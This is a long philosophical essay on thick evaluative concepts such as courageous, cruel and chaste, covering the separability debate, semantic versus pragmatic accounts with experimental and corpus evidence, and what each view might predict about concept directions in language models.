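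Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, showed that even an attitude carried by tone of voice can affect which things a word covers. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) recounts his example of people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer, but spare Pavarotti because they admire him too much. The description and the sneer are clearly separate, yet the sneered word covers fewer people than "fat" does, and an outsider who can recognise fatness won't know whom the speakers will spare.

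The argument can also threaten inseparabilists. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though the everyday concept of water doesn't include hydrogen. Similarly, someone could think that *courageous* has no parts and still believe that it has the same extension as some undiscovered non-evaluative description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the outsider would be just as much of a problem for that view. The argument tests whether a matching description exists, and people on both sides of the separability debate can say that it doesn't.

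McDowell also argued more broadly that no set of rules could capture our moral judgements. Elstein and Hurka reply that this would apply to *good* and *right* as much as to *courageous*. If no rule captures what is good, rules will also fail to capture any concept that contains *good* as a part, so a separabilist should expect them to fail for *courageous*.

### Better ways to take courage apart

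Separabilists therefore need an analysis in which the evaluation helps to decide which acts count as courageous. In 1992, Stephan Burton proposed that to apply a thick concept is to call something good or bad because of a particular instance of some description. To call an act courageous is to call it good in some respect because of this instance of sticking to one's guns at great personal risk. The neighbour who goes in for the child and the one who goes in for the hat both stick to their guns at great personal risk, but only the first one's doing so makes the act good, so only the first is courageous. An outsider who could recognise risk and determination perfectly would still not know which acts the villagers would applaud.

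Burton's proposal doesn't explain why one instance of the description makes an act good and another doesn't. If we can tell only by consulting our sense of what is courageous, the analysis is circular. If we could tell by using a manageable set of non-evaluative rules, Roberts notes, we could add those rules to the description. The description would then have the same extension as *courageous*, which McDowell's argument rules out. So Burton has to deny that such rules exist, and give up the principle that if certain features make one act good, they make every act that has them good.

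Elstein and Hurka keep that principle and offer two patterns of analysis. In the first, a thick concept specifies the general type of feature that makes something good but leaves open which features of that type do so. Their example is *just*, applied to distributions. Calling a distribution *just* means saying that it is good and that it has some features, belonging to it as a distribution, that would make any distribution good. The concept leaves open whether the relevant feature is equality or reward according to merit. An egalitarian and a believer in merit can therefore disagree about justice while using the same concept. If the full description were part of the meaning, they would be using two different concepts.

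Jonathan Dancy, an inseparabilist, objected that it makes no sense to say a word has some descriptive meaning but not enough to fix its extension, because any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive part of *just* has its own extension, namely all distributions, but reply that getting from there to the extension of *just* takes a judgement about which distributions are good. This reply seems right. The descriptive part of *prize-winning tomato* likewise has its own extension, all tomatoes, which is wider than the extension of the whole phrase.

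The second pattern is for virtues and vices, the usual examples in this debate. It puts another evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of *courageous*, which they intend as a sketch, comes to this:

- the act is good;
- the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm;
- any act with that second property is good because of it.

The first clause is a global evaluation, since it applies to every courageous act. The word "goods" in the second clause is an embedded evaluation, which applies to what the agent is trying to achieve. Elstein and Hurka contrast the Spartans at Thermopylae, who died to protect Greek civilisation, with someone who refuses to hand a nickel to an armed robber. Both risk death, but keeping a nickel is not worth dying for.

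The analysis handles the burning house well, since a child's life outweighs the danger and a hat does not. Whether the third neighbour is courageous depends on how much good it does to save a novel, which is what people who disagree about the case would argue about. The embedded evaluation also matters outside questions of courage, because a novel worth saving from a fire was also worth paying someone to copy beforehand.

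The same pattern gives an account of *cruel*. Hilary Putnam had argued that no separabilist could define cruelty as causing deep suffering. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone who deliberately leads a young person astray to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty is causing some evil because one wants it or is indifferent to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and the waste of a great talent is an evil even if it doesn't hurt. The embedded evaluation here is "evil", which covers the wasted talent where "suffering" did not.

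An inseparabilist might accept the form of the analysis but argue that we can tell whether the novel is good in the way that matters to courage only by first judging whether the rescue was courageous. Elstein and Hurka reply that *good* would then mean something different in the analysis of each virtue. It would be very strange if someone could know that the novel was worth dying for but have no idea whether it was worth sticking with through a few distractions, just because the first question concerns courage and the second concerns integrity. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the three-part form, but it doesn't address those who reject the form altogether. Elstein and Hurka claim only to have answered one influential argument.

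The analysis also excludes cases that ordinary speakers may want to include. Suppose a fourth neighbour goes into the fire to steal the family's jewellery. The theft is not a good that outweighs the danger, so the analysis does not count the thief as courageous. But some people would call the act courageous and think it a pity that the cause was so bad. Elstein and Hurka leave open whether the goal must really be good or whether a blameless belief that it is good is enough, but a thief who knows that stealing is wrong would fail either test.

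On Brent Kyle's expansion view, the evaluation and the description are more tightly connected. If someone says "Chuck is ready", the listener has to fill in what Chuck is ready for, such as work or a party. Kyle calls the filled-in version an expanded content and suggests that thick concepts are expanded contents of thin terms. *Admirable* is *worthy* expanded to *worthy of admiration*, and *kind* is *good* expanded to something like *good to someone as an end*. *Courageous* is *true*, in the sense of loyal, expanded to *true to a good cause despite risk*.

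On this view, the description completes the evaluation the way "for work" completes "ready". An outsider couldn't learn the description first as a separate classification, so McDowell's argument doesn't apply. But the view is still a form of separability, because the thin concept is a component of the thick one. Kyle's abstract on PhilArchive presents the view as having many of the features that inseparabilists want.

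The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of telling courage from recklessness. Suppose a neighbour charges through the front door to save the child when firefighters already have a ladder at the child's window. This neighbour is true to a good cause despite the risk, but we would probably call the act reckless. The wording of Elstein and Hurka's analysis also has trouble with this case, since the neighbour does accept the danger for the sake of a child's life. Their underlying idea, that the reasons for accepting the harm must outweigh the reasons against it, fits the case better, because going in adds little or nothing to the child's chances. Kyle could add a similar condition, but it could not rely on a prior grasp of *courageous*.

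### Does courage have a shape?

McDowell had a deeper reason for thinking that the outsider would fail. The shape of a concept is whatever all the things that fall under it really have in common, and according to the shapelessness thesis, evaluative concepts have no non-evaluative shape. On this view, courageous acts share no similarity that we could state without evaluating them. The thesis is about the acts themselves as well as our words for them. Chemists found something that all samples of water have in common, but if *courageous* is shapeless, there is no such discovery for an outsider to make about courageous acts.

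This is compatible with a principle that most philosophers accept, that there can be no evaluative difference without a non-evaluative difference. If two rescues are alike in every detail of the fire, the danger, the motive and the outcome, they must both be courageous or both not. But McDowell pointed out that the principle doesn't guarantee a non-evaluative pattern shared by different courageous acts. It leaves open whether the neighbour who saves a child has anything non-evaluative in common with a clerk who reports a corrupt boss or a patient who agrees to a dangerous trial.

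Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little making a similar point about cruelty. A kick aimed at a dog, a joke at a thin-skinned person's expense and a forgotten party invitation might all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. Little thinks we can't say what the cruel acts share, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

These examples suggest that the concepts are shapeless, but they don't prove it. Roberts, who thinks inseparabilists need this thesis, says that McDowell doesn't even claim to argue for it and that neither side has a conclusive argument. Väyrynen reports that the strongest conclusion anyone has explicitly defended is Simon Kirchin's claim that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless. The main support for the thesis is that it would explain why the outsider fails. That gives someone like Hare, who thinks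 the outsider could succeed, no reason to accept it, and it is a weak reason for anyone else if there is another good explanation.

Väyrynen points out that *painful* isn't evaluative in the relevant sense, yet it is just as hard to say which experiences are painful without using the concept of pain. A burn, a migraine and a stubbed toe have little else in common. The same may be true of biological terms for bodily structures, because a structure can keep its role in development even when the genes or molecules beneath it change. Philosophers have also struggled to define *horse* and *red* in independent terms. These cases show only that, for many concepts, we can't specify what the concept applies to without using the concept itself. So if we can't specify which acts are courageous without using *courageous*, the reason need not be that the word is evaluative.

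One could accept the parallel and conclude that, in nearly every area of thought, understanding depends on taking part in a practice. McDowell makes a related claim about arithmetic, that following the rule for a series depends on inclinations people acquire in learning it. Väyrynen replies that anyone who defends shapelessness this way takes on a sweeping and controversial view of thought in general, which most supporters of the thesis show no sign of wanting.

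Context may also make concepts look more shapeless than they are. An old bumblebee is far younger than an old redwood because the standard for *old* depends on what we are talking about. Väyrynen notes that the standard for courage also varies with context, and differs between standing up to a school bully and saving a civilisation. If we fix the context, the pattern may become much easier to see. Suppose the villagers have settled that people and irreplaceable papers are worth entering a fire for and that clothes are not. An outsider who knew this could predict quite well which rescues they would call courageous, and we could state what those rescues have in common by listing people and irreplaceable papers.

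A defender of McDowell would answer, correctly, that the list came from the villagers' values. But this supports the separabilists as much as it supports McDowell, because it suggests that once the evaluations have fixed the standard, applying it may be descriptive.

Thick concepts could be separable even if the shapelessness thesis were true. Roberts constructs an analysis of *tactful* to show this, and it also applies to *courageous*. On this analysis, a courageous act is one that concerns risk and is good because of certain features, where those features form no non-evaluative pattern across cases. *Courageous* is then shapeless but still contains *good* as a part. Some philosophers deny that *courageous* is evaluative in meaning, and Väyrynen further concludes that shapelessness could not even establish that it is.

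### A concept without parts

Inseparabilists therefore need a positive account of thick concepts. According to Roberts, they must hold that calling an act courageous is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling the act good. We may be able to say roughly what sort of features matter to courage, such as how the agent responds to danger. But we have to judge case by case which features make a particular act courageous, and no general principle will settle it in advance.

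Roberts illustrates this with tact. Leaving a conversation without drawing attention to oneself can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually rude, but it may be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. In the manuscript case, on this view, we look at what the neighbour did, and why, and judge whether it was courageous, without first working out how good it is to save a novel and comparing this with the danger. That may be closer to how people make such judgements. But an account of how we reach a judgement need not be an account of what the concept consists of, and Elstein and Hurka can agree that we sometimes recognise courage before we can say what good it served.

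Williams gives a more direct reason to doubt that *good* is a component. He imagines a society that uses thick concepts but never steps back to ask whether its practices are good or bad. Its members could know that an act was, in their terms, courageous without having the concept *good*. If that is possible, *good* can't be part of their concept of courage. But a separabilist will say that people who admire some risks, scorn others and teach their children the difference already have the concept *good*, even if they have no word for it. The example seems to persuade mainly people who already think that thick concepts can exist without thin ones.

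Inseparabilists also have to explain how a concept without parts can both describe and evaluate. If "descriptive" means "non-evaluative", it would be contradictory for a single concept to be wholly both. They can explain the descriptive side through what a concept implies. *Red* implies *coloured*, but it isn't *coloured* plus something else, since only redness distinguishes red from the other colours. Similarly, *courageous* might imply that there was danger without containing *danger* as a component.

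Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas apply the same model to evaluation. They suggest that *brutal* stands to *bad* as *red* stands to *coloured*. By extension, being courageous would be a specific way of being good, and nothing could be added to *good* to get *courageous*. But the model may not fit courage, because Elstein and Hurka have a fairly good, if imperfect, account of what to add, while nobody can say what to add to *coloured* to get *red*. The model also conflicts with Roberts's version of inseparability, on which *courageous* doesn't get its evaluative character from any connection with *good*.

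Dancy explains the evaluative side through what he calls practical relevance. Water matters to what we should do only because of something else, such as thirst or a fire to put out. When courage matters to what we should do, it needs no such explanation, and someone who can pick out courageous acts but doesn't see why they might matter has not fully grasped the concept. This captures a real difference between *courageous* and *water*. But some philosophers think that nobody has a reason to do anything unless it connects with their own motives, and on their view courage needs that further explanation as much as water does. *Lewd* is also awkward for Dancy, because people who reject the sexual morality behind the word seem to understand it perfectly well, yet don't think that an act's being lewd matters in itself. Separabilists have a simpler explanation, which is that *courageous* matters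 to action because it contains *good*.

Kirchin avoids the contradiction in another way, by denying that thick concepts are partly non-evaluative. According to *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, a review in *Mind*, his book *Thick Evaluation* (2017) treats them as just as purely evaluative as thin concepts, but often more specific. On this view, *courageous* is a more precise verdict than *good*. But that precision doesn't by itself explain why a listener can infer from the word that there was danger. The review adds that Kirchin doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument, but argues that inseparability makes better sense of thick concepts overall.

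Most separabilists now agree that McDowell's outsider would fail, so that thought experiment can't settle the dispute, but one with a different outsider might. Suppose someone knows everything about the fire and everything about what is good and bad, including exactly how much a child's life, a novel and a hat are worth, but has never had the concept of courage. If Elstein and Hurka are right, this person could work out which neighbours were courageous, at least wherever the concept is not vague. Roberts's view implies that the person would still be missing something, because no amount of knowledge about good and bad adds up to a judgement about courage.

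## Is the evaluation part of a thick word's meaning or only of its use?

Inseparabilists and most separabilists assume that the praise in *courageous* is part of the word's meaning. Some philosophers think the praise comes instead from how people use the word.

On the semantic view, the most widely accepted one, the evaluation must be correct for the sentence to be true, so "That was cruel" is true only if the act was bad in some way. On pragmatic views, the sentence can be true even if the act wasn't bad at all, and the speaker conveys the condemnation in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one way with the sentence "Shaq is tall but agile", where "but" suggests that agility is unexpected in someone so tall. The sentence is still true if nobody finds this unexpected, although "but" is then an odd word to use.

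The dispute is only about the global evaluation, the overall verdict on the act. Pragmatists can accept embedded evaluations, so both sides can agree that the neighbour who ran into the burning house for a hat was not courageous. They disagree about whether a speaker who calls the child's rescuer courageous also states that the rescue was good, or only leads listeners to think the speaker approves of it.

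### Cruel, frugal and chaste

The simplest evidence for the semantic view is that it sounds very odd to call an act "cruel and not bad in any way". If the act's badness is part of what makes the sentence true, the speaker has contradicted themselves, like someone who calls Tom a married bachelor. But a sentence can sound odd without being contradictory. It is almost as strange to say that Shaq is tall but agile and that there is nothing unexpected about his agility. So the oddness shows that the condemnation is hard to remove from "cruel", but it doesn't show why.

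Reversals, in which a thick word carries the opposite of its usual evaluation, seem to favour the pragmatic view, though even Väyrynen, who defends a pragmatic view, considers them compatible with the semantic one. Simon Blackburn observed that *frugal*, usually praise, becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is to dispense hospitality. R. M. Hare suggested that a speaker might relish the cruelty of an act as "just what made it such fun". If the evaluation were part of the meaning, one might expect it to stay the same. But the critic of the frugal host may be using context to convey a criticism that the word doesn't contain, much as a referee can criticise a job applicant by praising their handwriting. Jonathan Dancy thinks the meaning itself allows for different evaluations in different contexts.

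Words whose evaluation some speakers reject provide better evidence. *Chaste* normally conveys that a certain kind of sexual restraint is good. People who disagree tend to avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", as either view would predict. But they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or "Isolde might be chaste", or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" None of these sentences implies that Isolde is chaste, so none praises her, but they all still convey approval of chastity. A word's truth conditions don't normally carry over to such sentences. For example, "Tom is a bachelor" implies that Tom is unmarried, but "Is Tom a bachelor?" does not.

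What a speaker takes for granted survives when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. Someone who asks "Has Sue stopped smoking?" or says "Sue hasn't stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. Linguists call this a presupposition, and Cepollaro, in *The semantics and pragmatics of slurs and thick terms*, argues that thick words and slurs both carry evaluations as presuppositions. One worry is that speakers usually expect listeners to accept what they presuppose, but they can't expect this of a listener who objects to the whole idea of chastity.

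In 2013, Väyrynen, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed an account that avoids this problem. It treats the evaluation as an implication that is normally "not at issue". Someone who calls a show lewd mainly wants to assert that it is lewd, while assuming in the background that lewd things tend to be bad in a certain way. The audience need not share this assumption, but they recognise it because they know that most people who use the word disapprove of such things. Because the evaluation is in the background, it remains when the word is used in a question or denial. And because it comes from what listeners know about speakers, a speaker can sometimes use the word without it.

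In Matti Eklund's example, someone says that a carnival was a lot of fun but wasn't lewd, and adds, "I hope it'll be lewd next year." The speaker plainly has nothing against lewdness. If something had to be bad in some way to be lewd, the speaker would be hoping for something bad, yet the remark sounds fine to many people. Those who think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning may have to say that the speaker isn't using "lewd" literally.

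Brent Kyle tries to explain the evidence about *chaste* without giving up the semantic view. When someone says that Sue isn't happy, listeners tend to gather that she is unhappy, though she may be neither. Likewise, "Isolde isn't chaste" suggests that she is unchaste, and people who reject the morality behind the word don't want to suggest that either. Kyle has a different explanation for why they avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste or saying that she might be. If chastity has to be good and sexual restraint isn't, then nothing is chaste, and someone who believes this has no reason to wonder whether Isolde is. Similarly, people who don't believe in witches are reluctant to ask whether a neighbour is one, but magic is still part of what "witch" means. Kyle needs two explanations where a pragmatic view needs one, which seems a minor drawback, but neither explanation covers the carnival example.

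Eklund has offered two other replies. The first is that thick words convey two evaluations. One is of Isolde and is part of the word's meaning, and the other is approval of valuing people for such restraint. Only the second survives in "Is Isolde chaste?" This seems right about the question, but the speaker at the carnival appears to drop both evaluations. Eklund's more radical reply is that a word's meaning might include a condition that competent speakers can reject and that the things it applies to don't meet. *Chaste* would then imply *good* as a matter of meaning, even though there is nothing good about the people it correctly describes. This can account for the carnival speaker, but only by weakening the connection between what a word means and what it is true of.

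Eklund also raises a difficulty for Väyrynen. If people can object to *good* and *bad* as they do to *chaste*, the same evidence would suggest that even these words convey evaluation only through their use. Most philosophers would take that as a reason to distrust the evidence.

### Can a speaker take the evaluation back?

These arguments rely on philosophers' sense of what sounds odd. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter instead asked ordinary speakers, using a standard test from linguistics. Someone who says they ate some of the cookies suggests they didn't eat them all. They can take back that suggestion without contradicting themselves, because it is only a conversational implicature, something listeners infer beyond the words' literal meaning. If the condemnation in "rude" is also a conversational implicature, a speaker should be able to take it back just as easily.

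A first study in 2020 found that speakers could not. Willemsen and Reuter (2021) reported a second experiment, with an improved design, in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. They recruited 868 English speakers online and excluded 89 who failed a short training on what "contradict" means. Each of the remaining 779 participants read four or six sentences of a single kind, in which a speaker named Sally asserted one thing and denied that she was thereby saying another. Participants rated whether Sally had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The table gives one example of each kind of sentence and the average rating for that kind.

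| Sally says | She denies saying | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a couch" | that it is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |
| "Amy's behavior last week was rude" | something negative about the behaviour | 7.29 |
| "Amy is rude" | something negative about Amy | 7.21 |
| "Amy is friendly" | something positive about Amy | 6.22 |
| "Amy's behavior last week was friendly" | something positive about the behaviour | 5.98 |
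| "Zoe ate some of the cookies" | that she didn't eat all of them | 3.04 |
| "This chocolate is good value-for-money" | that they should buy it | 2.70 |

The negative words were *cowardly*, *cruel*, *manipulative*, *rude*, *selfish* and *vicious*, and the positive ones were *compassionate*, *courageous*, *friendly*, *generous*, *honest* and *virtuous*. The average across all twelve was about 6.7, significantly lower than the average for sentences like the one about the couch, where the denied information is part of the word's meaning. So the semantic view's prediction was, strictly speaking, wrong, but the pragmatic view's prediction was much further off. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the data support the semantic view over the pragmatic one.

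The data count strongly against treating the evaluation as an ordinary implicature. They count much less against other pragmatic views, as Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge, because presuppositions and the surprise conveyed by "but" are also hard to take back. Väyrynen agrees that people can't deny the evaluation as directly as they can an implicature. The experiment also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, so it didn't test *chaste* or *lewd*, which provide some of the best evidence for a pragmatic view. In a commentary published with Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Cepollaro adds that both sides can explain the results that seem to count against them, semanticists by saying that participants charitably read some of the sentences as non-literal, and pragmatists by saying that a very routine association is hard to set aside.

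Ratings also differed a lot between words. For behaviour, *cruel* averaged 8.05, almost the same as the couch sentence on its own (8.07). *Honest* averaged 5.12, near the middle of the scale, with answers spread widely on both sides, which fits the suggestion that *honest* may be vague between thick and descriptive. But small gaps on this scale may mean little, since one of the four sentences meant as plain contradictions, about a lake, averaged only 6.10, below *compassionate* at 6.60.

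### Why honesty is easier to take back than cruelty

Every positive word scored lower than its negative opposite. The negative words as a group did not differ significantly from sentences like the one about the couch, so most of the evidence against the semantic view comes from the positive words. Willemsen and Reuter call this difference between positive and negative words the polarity effect. They had predicted it, but no philosophical account of thick concepts had.

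One explanation is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, or courageous for the wrong reasons, but rarely imagine someone being cruel for good reasons. Participants took slightly longer over the positive sentences (for behaviour, 7.5 seconds against 6.6 for the negative ones), perhaps because they were thinking of such cases. But the effect also appeared when Sally was describing Amy's character, and an honest character is much harder to fault than a single honest remark. Another explanation is that calling someone cruel can damage their reputation, so people are less willing to let the speaker take it back. If so, the high rating for *cruel* would partly reflect disapproval of Sally.

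Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, attribute the effect to what people expect of one another. A cashier who hands over the correct change is honest, but nobody would praise them for it. Positive words therefore have a "deflated" use, in which speakers say only that someone met the minimum standard. People expect no minimum amount of cruelty, so *cruel* has no such use. In one experiment, they varied whether a person's behaviour merely met expectations or exceeded them. When it merely met them, participants took a positive thick word to express little or no praise.

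Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, also found the effect for thin words such as *good* and *bad*. Hardly anyone doubts that *good* is evaluative in meaning, so the lower ratings for *honest* and *courageous* are poor evidence that their positive evaluation is only part of their use.

The effect may also be less general than these studies suggest. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) combined the same kind of test with other tasks in English, Dutch and Italian, and found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words.

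Bernard Williams thought that thick concepts also give people reasons to act, but speakers can take back the implied reason fairly easily. In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens had 601 people judge sentences in which, for example, Sally calls what Robin did cruel but denies saying that Robin should have acted differently. Sentences with evaluative words averaged 3.80 on the same nine-point scale, close to 3.66 for implicatures and far below 8.01 for contradictions like the couch sentence. Those with positive thick words averaged only 2.36, lower than the 2.78 for descriptive words such as "ordinary".

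In two other experiments, Willemsen and Martens found that people do expect descriptions such as "cruel" and "rude" to count against an option when someone is deciding what to do. So the link with action is real but easy to cancel. It may even be stronger than the cancellation ratings suggest, because a cruel act can still be the best one available. Someone can deny that Robin should have acted differently and still accept that the cruelty was a reason against the act.

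### "Truly courageous" and "truly sunny"

Philosophers choose their examples of thick words largely by intuition. Dictionaries that rate how positive or negative a word is are no substitute, since one widely used dictionary gives "honest" and "sunny" the same score, +0.76. People like sunny days, but calling a day sunny doesn't express approval the way calling a person honest does.

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, tried to separate the two by counting how often people put "truly" or "really" in front of an adjective. They suspected that these modifiers often stress an evaluation, so that "truly honest" sounds more natural than "truly sunny". They took 45 adjectives and counted their uses in a large collection of contemporary American English. Each adjective x then received a score:

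eval(x) = ½ × (T(x) / average T + R(x) / average R)

T(x) is the share of the adjective's uses that follow "truly", and R(x) is the share that follow "really". For *courageous*, T is 2.74 per thousand uses, compared with an average of about 0.84 across all 45 adjectives, and R is 4.22, compared with an average of about 5.6. Dividing each value by its average gives about 3.3 and 0.75, and the mean of these ratios is 2.02.

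Thin words had an average score of 2.31, non-moral thick words such as *boring* and *delicious* 1.75, and moral thick words 0.99. Words that are pleasant or unpleasant without evaluating, such as *sunny* and *empty*, averaged only 0.25, about the same as purely descriptive words. Reuter and colleagues also counted "very" as a check, and it showed no such pattern. After they excluded two outliers, a simple statistical model based on the scores correctly classified 39 of the remaining 43 words (90.7%) as evaluative or non-evaluative. Always guessing "evaluative" would have been right for 55.8%.

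The model wrongly classed *rich* and *loud* as evaluative, and *friendly* and *cruel* as non-evaluative. *Cruel* scored 0.56, just below *rich* at 0.57. When Reuter and colleagues applied the model to disputed words, it gave *lewd* only an 8% chance of being evaluative and *happy* nearly 100%. The scores clearly track something that most evaluative words share, but people also use "really" to stress degree, as in "really loud".

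Another possibility is that thick words differ from others only in how pleasant or unpleasant they are. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that a word's pleasantness and the words it appears near in large collections of text both predict how easily speakers can cancel its evaluation. But in a 2024 talk, "In the Thick of It", Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani argued that thick words have characteristic properties that pleasantness can't explain, according to the abstract on The Experimental Philosophy Blog. *Thickness is more than affective valence* supports this view, finding that people responded differently to thick words and descriptive words even when the two were equally pleasant or unpleasant.

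None of this decides between the semantic and pragmatic views, because both expect people to use thick words to evaluate, and often to stress the evaluation. How often people stress the evaluation is also a poor guide to how hard it is to take back. Of the nine words in both the corpus study and the 2021 experiment, the evaluation was hardest to take back for *cruel*, which had the second-lowest corpus score, and second easiest for *courageous*, which had the highest. Perhaps "cruel" is so reliably negative that speakers seldom need to add "truly", whereas "courageous" can be faint praise without it.

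## What would each view lead us to expect inside a language model?

Hare, McDowell, and Elstein and Hurka were writing about people, so any prediction about a language model's activations is an inference from their views and an assumption about how language models represent concepts. If the prediction fails, the assumption may be wrong rather than the philosophical view.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

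The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, note that people have used this to mean at least three things. One is that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Another is that a linear probe can read the concept off an activation. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues prove that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies these three meanings, but their proof covers only a model's final layer, and most steering is applied at earlier layers.

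"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as anything that can vary in isolation. For example, changing "king" to "roi" or "queen" to "reine" changes the word's language but not the sex of the person it refers to. This definition is hard to apply to thick concepts. The evaluation in *courageous* would count as a separate concept only if we could change it while keeping the description fixed, and separabilists and inseparabilists disagree about whether that is possible.

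Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including singular and plural, country and capital, and English and French. For each concept, they measured how closely the difference between two paired words aligned with the average difference for the other pairs. The alignment was much stronger than for random pairs of words in every case except the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector changed the most likely ending of "Long live the" from "king" to "queen" without making a capitalized ending more likely.

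None of the 27 concepts is thick, but one may partly involve evaluation. Its word pairs contrast common synonyms with rare ones, and they include "bad" and "terrible", but "terrible" is also harsher than "bad".

Some concepts are clearly not single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days. On a circle, no constant vector can move every day to the next. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step turns about 51 degrees from the last, so the vector from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the one from Thursday to Friday.

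Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list other exceptions, such as spirals for numbers. These refute the strong claim that every concept is a direction, but the weaker claim that some concepts are directions is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can reply that the counterexample wasn't one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, layer, concept and set of texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. For thick concepts, the relevant question is whether the difference between, say, *courageous* and *reckless* is a direction at the layer where someone wants to steer.

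### Courageous is to reckless as frugal is to stingy

*Courageous* and *reckless* both describe someone who faces danger, but *courageous* is praise and *reckless* is criticism. *Frugal* and *stingy* both describe someone who spends little, and differ in the same way. *Cruel* and *cowardly* are both criticisms but describe quite different things.

Suppose a model's activation for each word were just a description plus an evaluation. In this invented example, the first two numbers encode the description and the third encodes the evaluation.

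| Word | Description | Evaluation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| courageous | faces danger (4, 0, 0) | good (0, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 2) |
| reckless | faces danger (4, 0, 0) | bad (0, 0, −2) | (4, 0, −2) |
| frugal | spends little (0, 3, 0) | good (0, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 2) |
| stingy | spends little (0, 3, 0) | bad (0, 0, −2) | (0, 3, −2) |
| cruel | causes suffering (2, −3, 0) | bad (0, 0, −2) | (2, −3, −2) |
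| cowardly | avoids danger (−4, 0, 0) | bad (0, 0, −2) | (−4, 0, −2) |

Subtracting *reckless* from *courageous* cancels the danger, and subtracting *stingy* from *frugal* cancels the thrift. Both leave (0, 0, 4). Subtracting *cowardly* from *cruel* cancels the evaluation instead and leaves (6, −3, 0).

Nobody knows in advance which numbers in a real model carry evaluation, but a researcher can still compute the two differences and take their cosine similarity. This means multiplying them entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the differences point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The additive model predicts 1, but real words differ in other ways too ("stingy" is more colloquial than "frugal"). A more realistic prediction is that, across many such pairs of words, the similarity will be well above that for random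 pairs.

Now suppose that description and evaluation interact, so that praising someone for facing danger involves something found neither in facing danger nor in praise generally. We can represent this by adding (3, 0, 0) to *courageous*, which makes it (7, 0, 2). *Courageous* minus *reckless* is then (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and its cosine similarity with *frugal* minus *stingy*, (0, 0, 4), is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. Steering *reckless* by adding *frugal* minus *stingy* still gives (4, 0, 2). That is exactly *courageous* in the additive model, but with the interaction it lacks the added (3, 0, 0).

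Either result would be hard to interpret. The differences could fail to line up even without any interaction if reckless people typically face greater dangers than courageous people, because the two words then wouldn't share a description. If the differences do line up, the shared direction might represent excess rather than badness in general, since *reckless* and *stingy* both suggest too much of something. One check would be whether *cruel* also falls at the bad end, because cruelty isn't too much of something harmless.

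### What the philosophers should predict

The additive model fits Burton's view better than Hare's and Stevenson's. Hare and Stevenson held that thick words add praise or blame to a description, and that the description alone settles what a word applies to. If *courageous* and *reckless* had the same description, they would apply to exactly the same acts, but people don't use them that way. Hare should therefore expect the two words to differ in description as well, and shouldn't expect perfectly parallel differences. On Burton's analysis, the same description can go with either verdict, and the verdict helps to settle which word applies.

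Elstein and Hurka include a further evaluation in the description, that the goods at stake outweigh the harm. On their view, *courageous* minus *reckless* should therefore represent whether the goods outweigh the harm, as well as overall approval. They also give us a more distinctive prediction, about the model's judgements. Suppose we change only the value of the manuscript in the burning house, from the last copy of a fine novel to a spare copy of a dull one. If a model's concept of courage works as they describe, the model should become less willing to call the rescue courageous, by about as much as its estimate of the manuscript's value falls.

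A separabilist could even expect the differences not to be parallel. Elstein and Hurka discuss Allan Gibbard's proposal that calling something lewd means saying that it warrants a special feeling of shock and censure, not just general disapproval. If courage and thrift each call for their own kind of approval, *courageous* minus *reckless* and *frugal* minus *stingy* will point in different directions, even though each word still divides into a description and an evaluation.

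Inseparabilists can accept parallel differences. Harcourt and Thomas compared *brutal* and *bad* to *red* and *coloured*. A model might well have a direction that all colour words share, but that wouldn't make *red* a compound of *coloured* and something else. In the same way, *cruel* and *stingy* could share a direction for badness without having *bad* as a part. Roberts's version suggests a different test. We could give a classifier a model's ratings of how dangerous each act was, how valuable its goal was and how good it was overall, and see whether the classifier can predict which acts the model calls courageous. If it can't, something may be missing from the separabilist analysis, though a separabilist would reasonably ask whether we had left out a relevant fact, such as the ladder already at the child's window.

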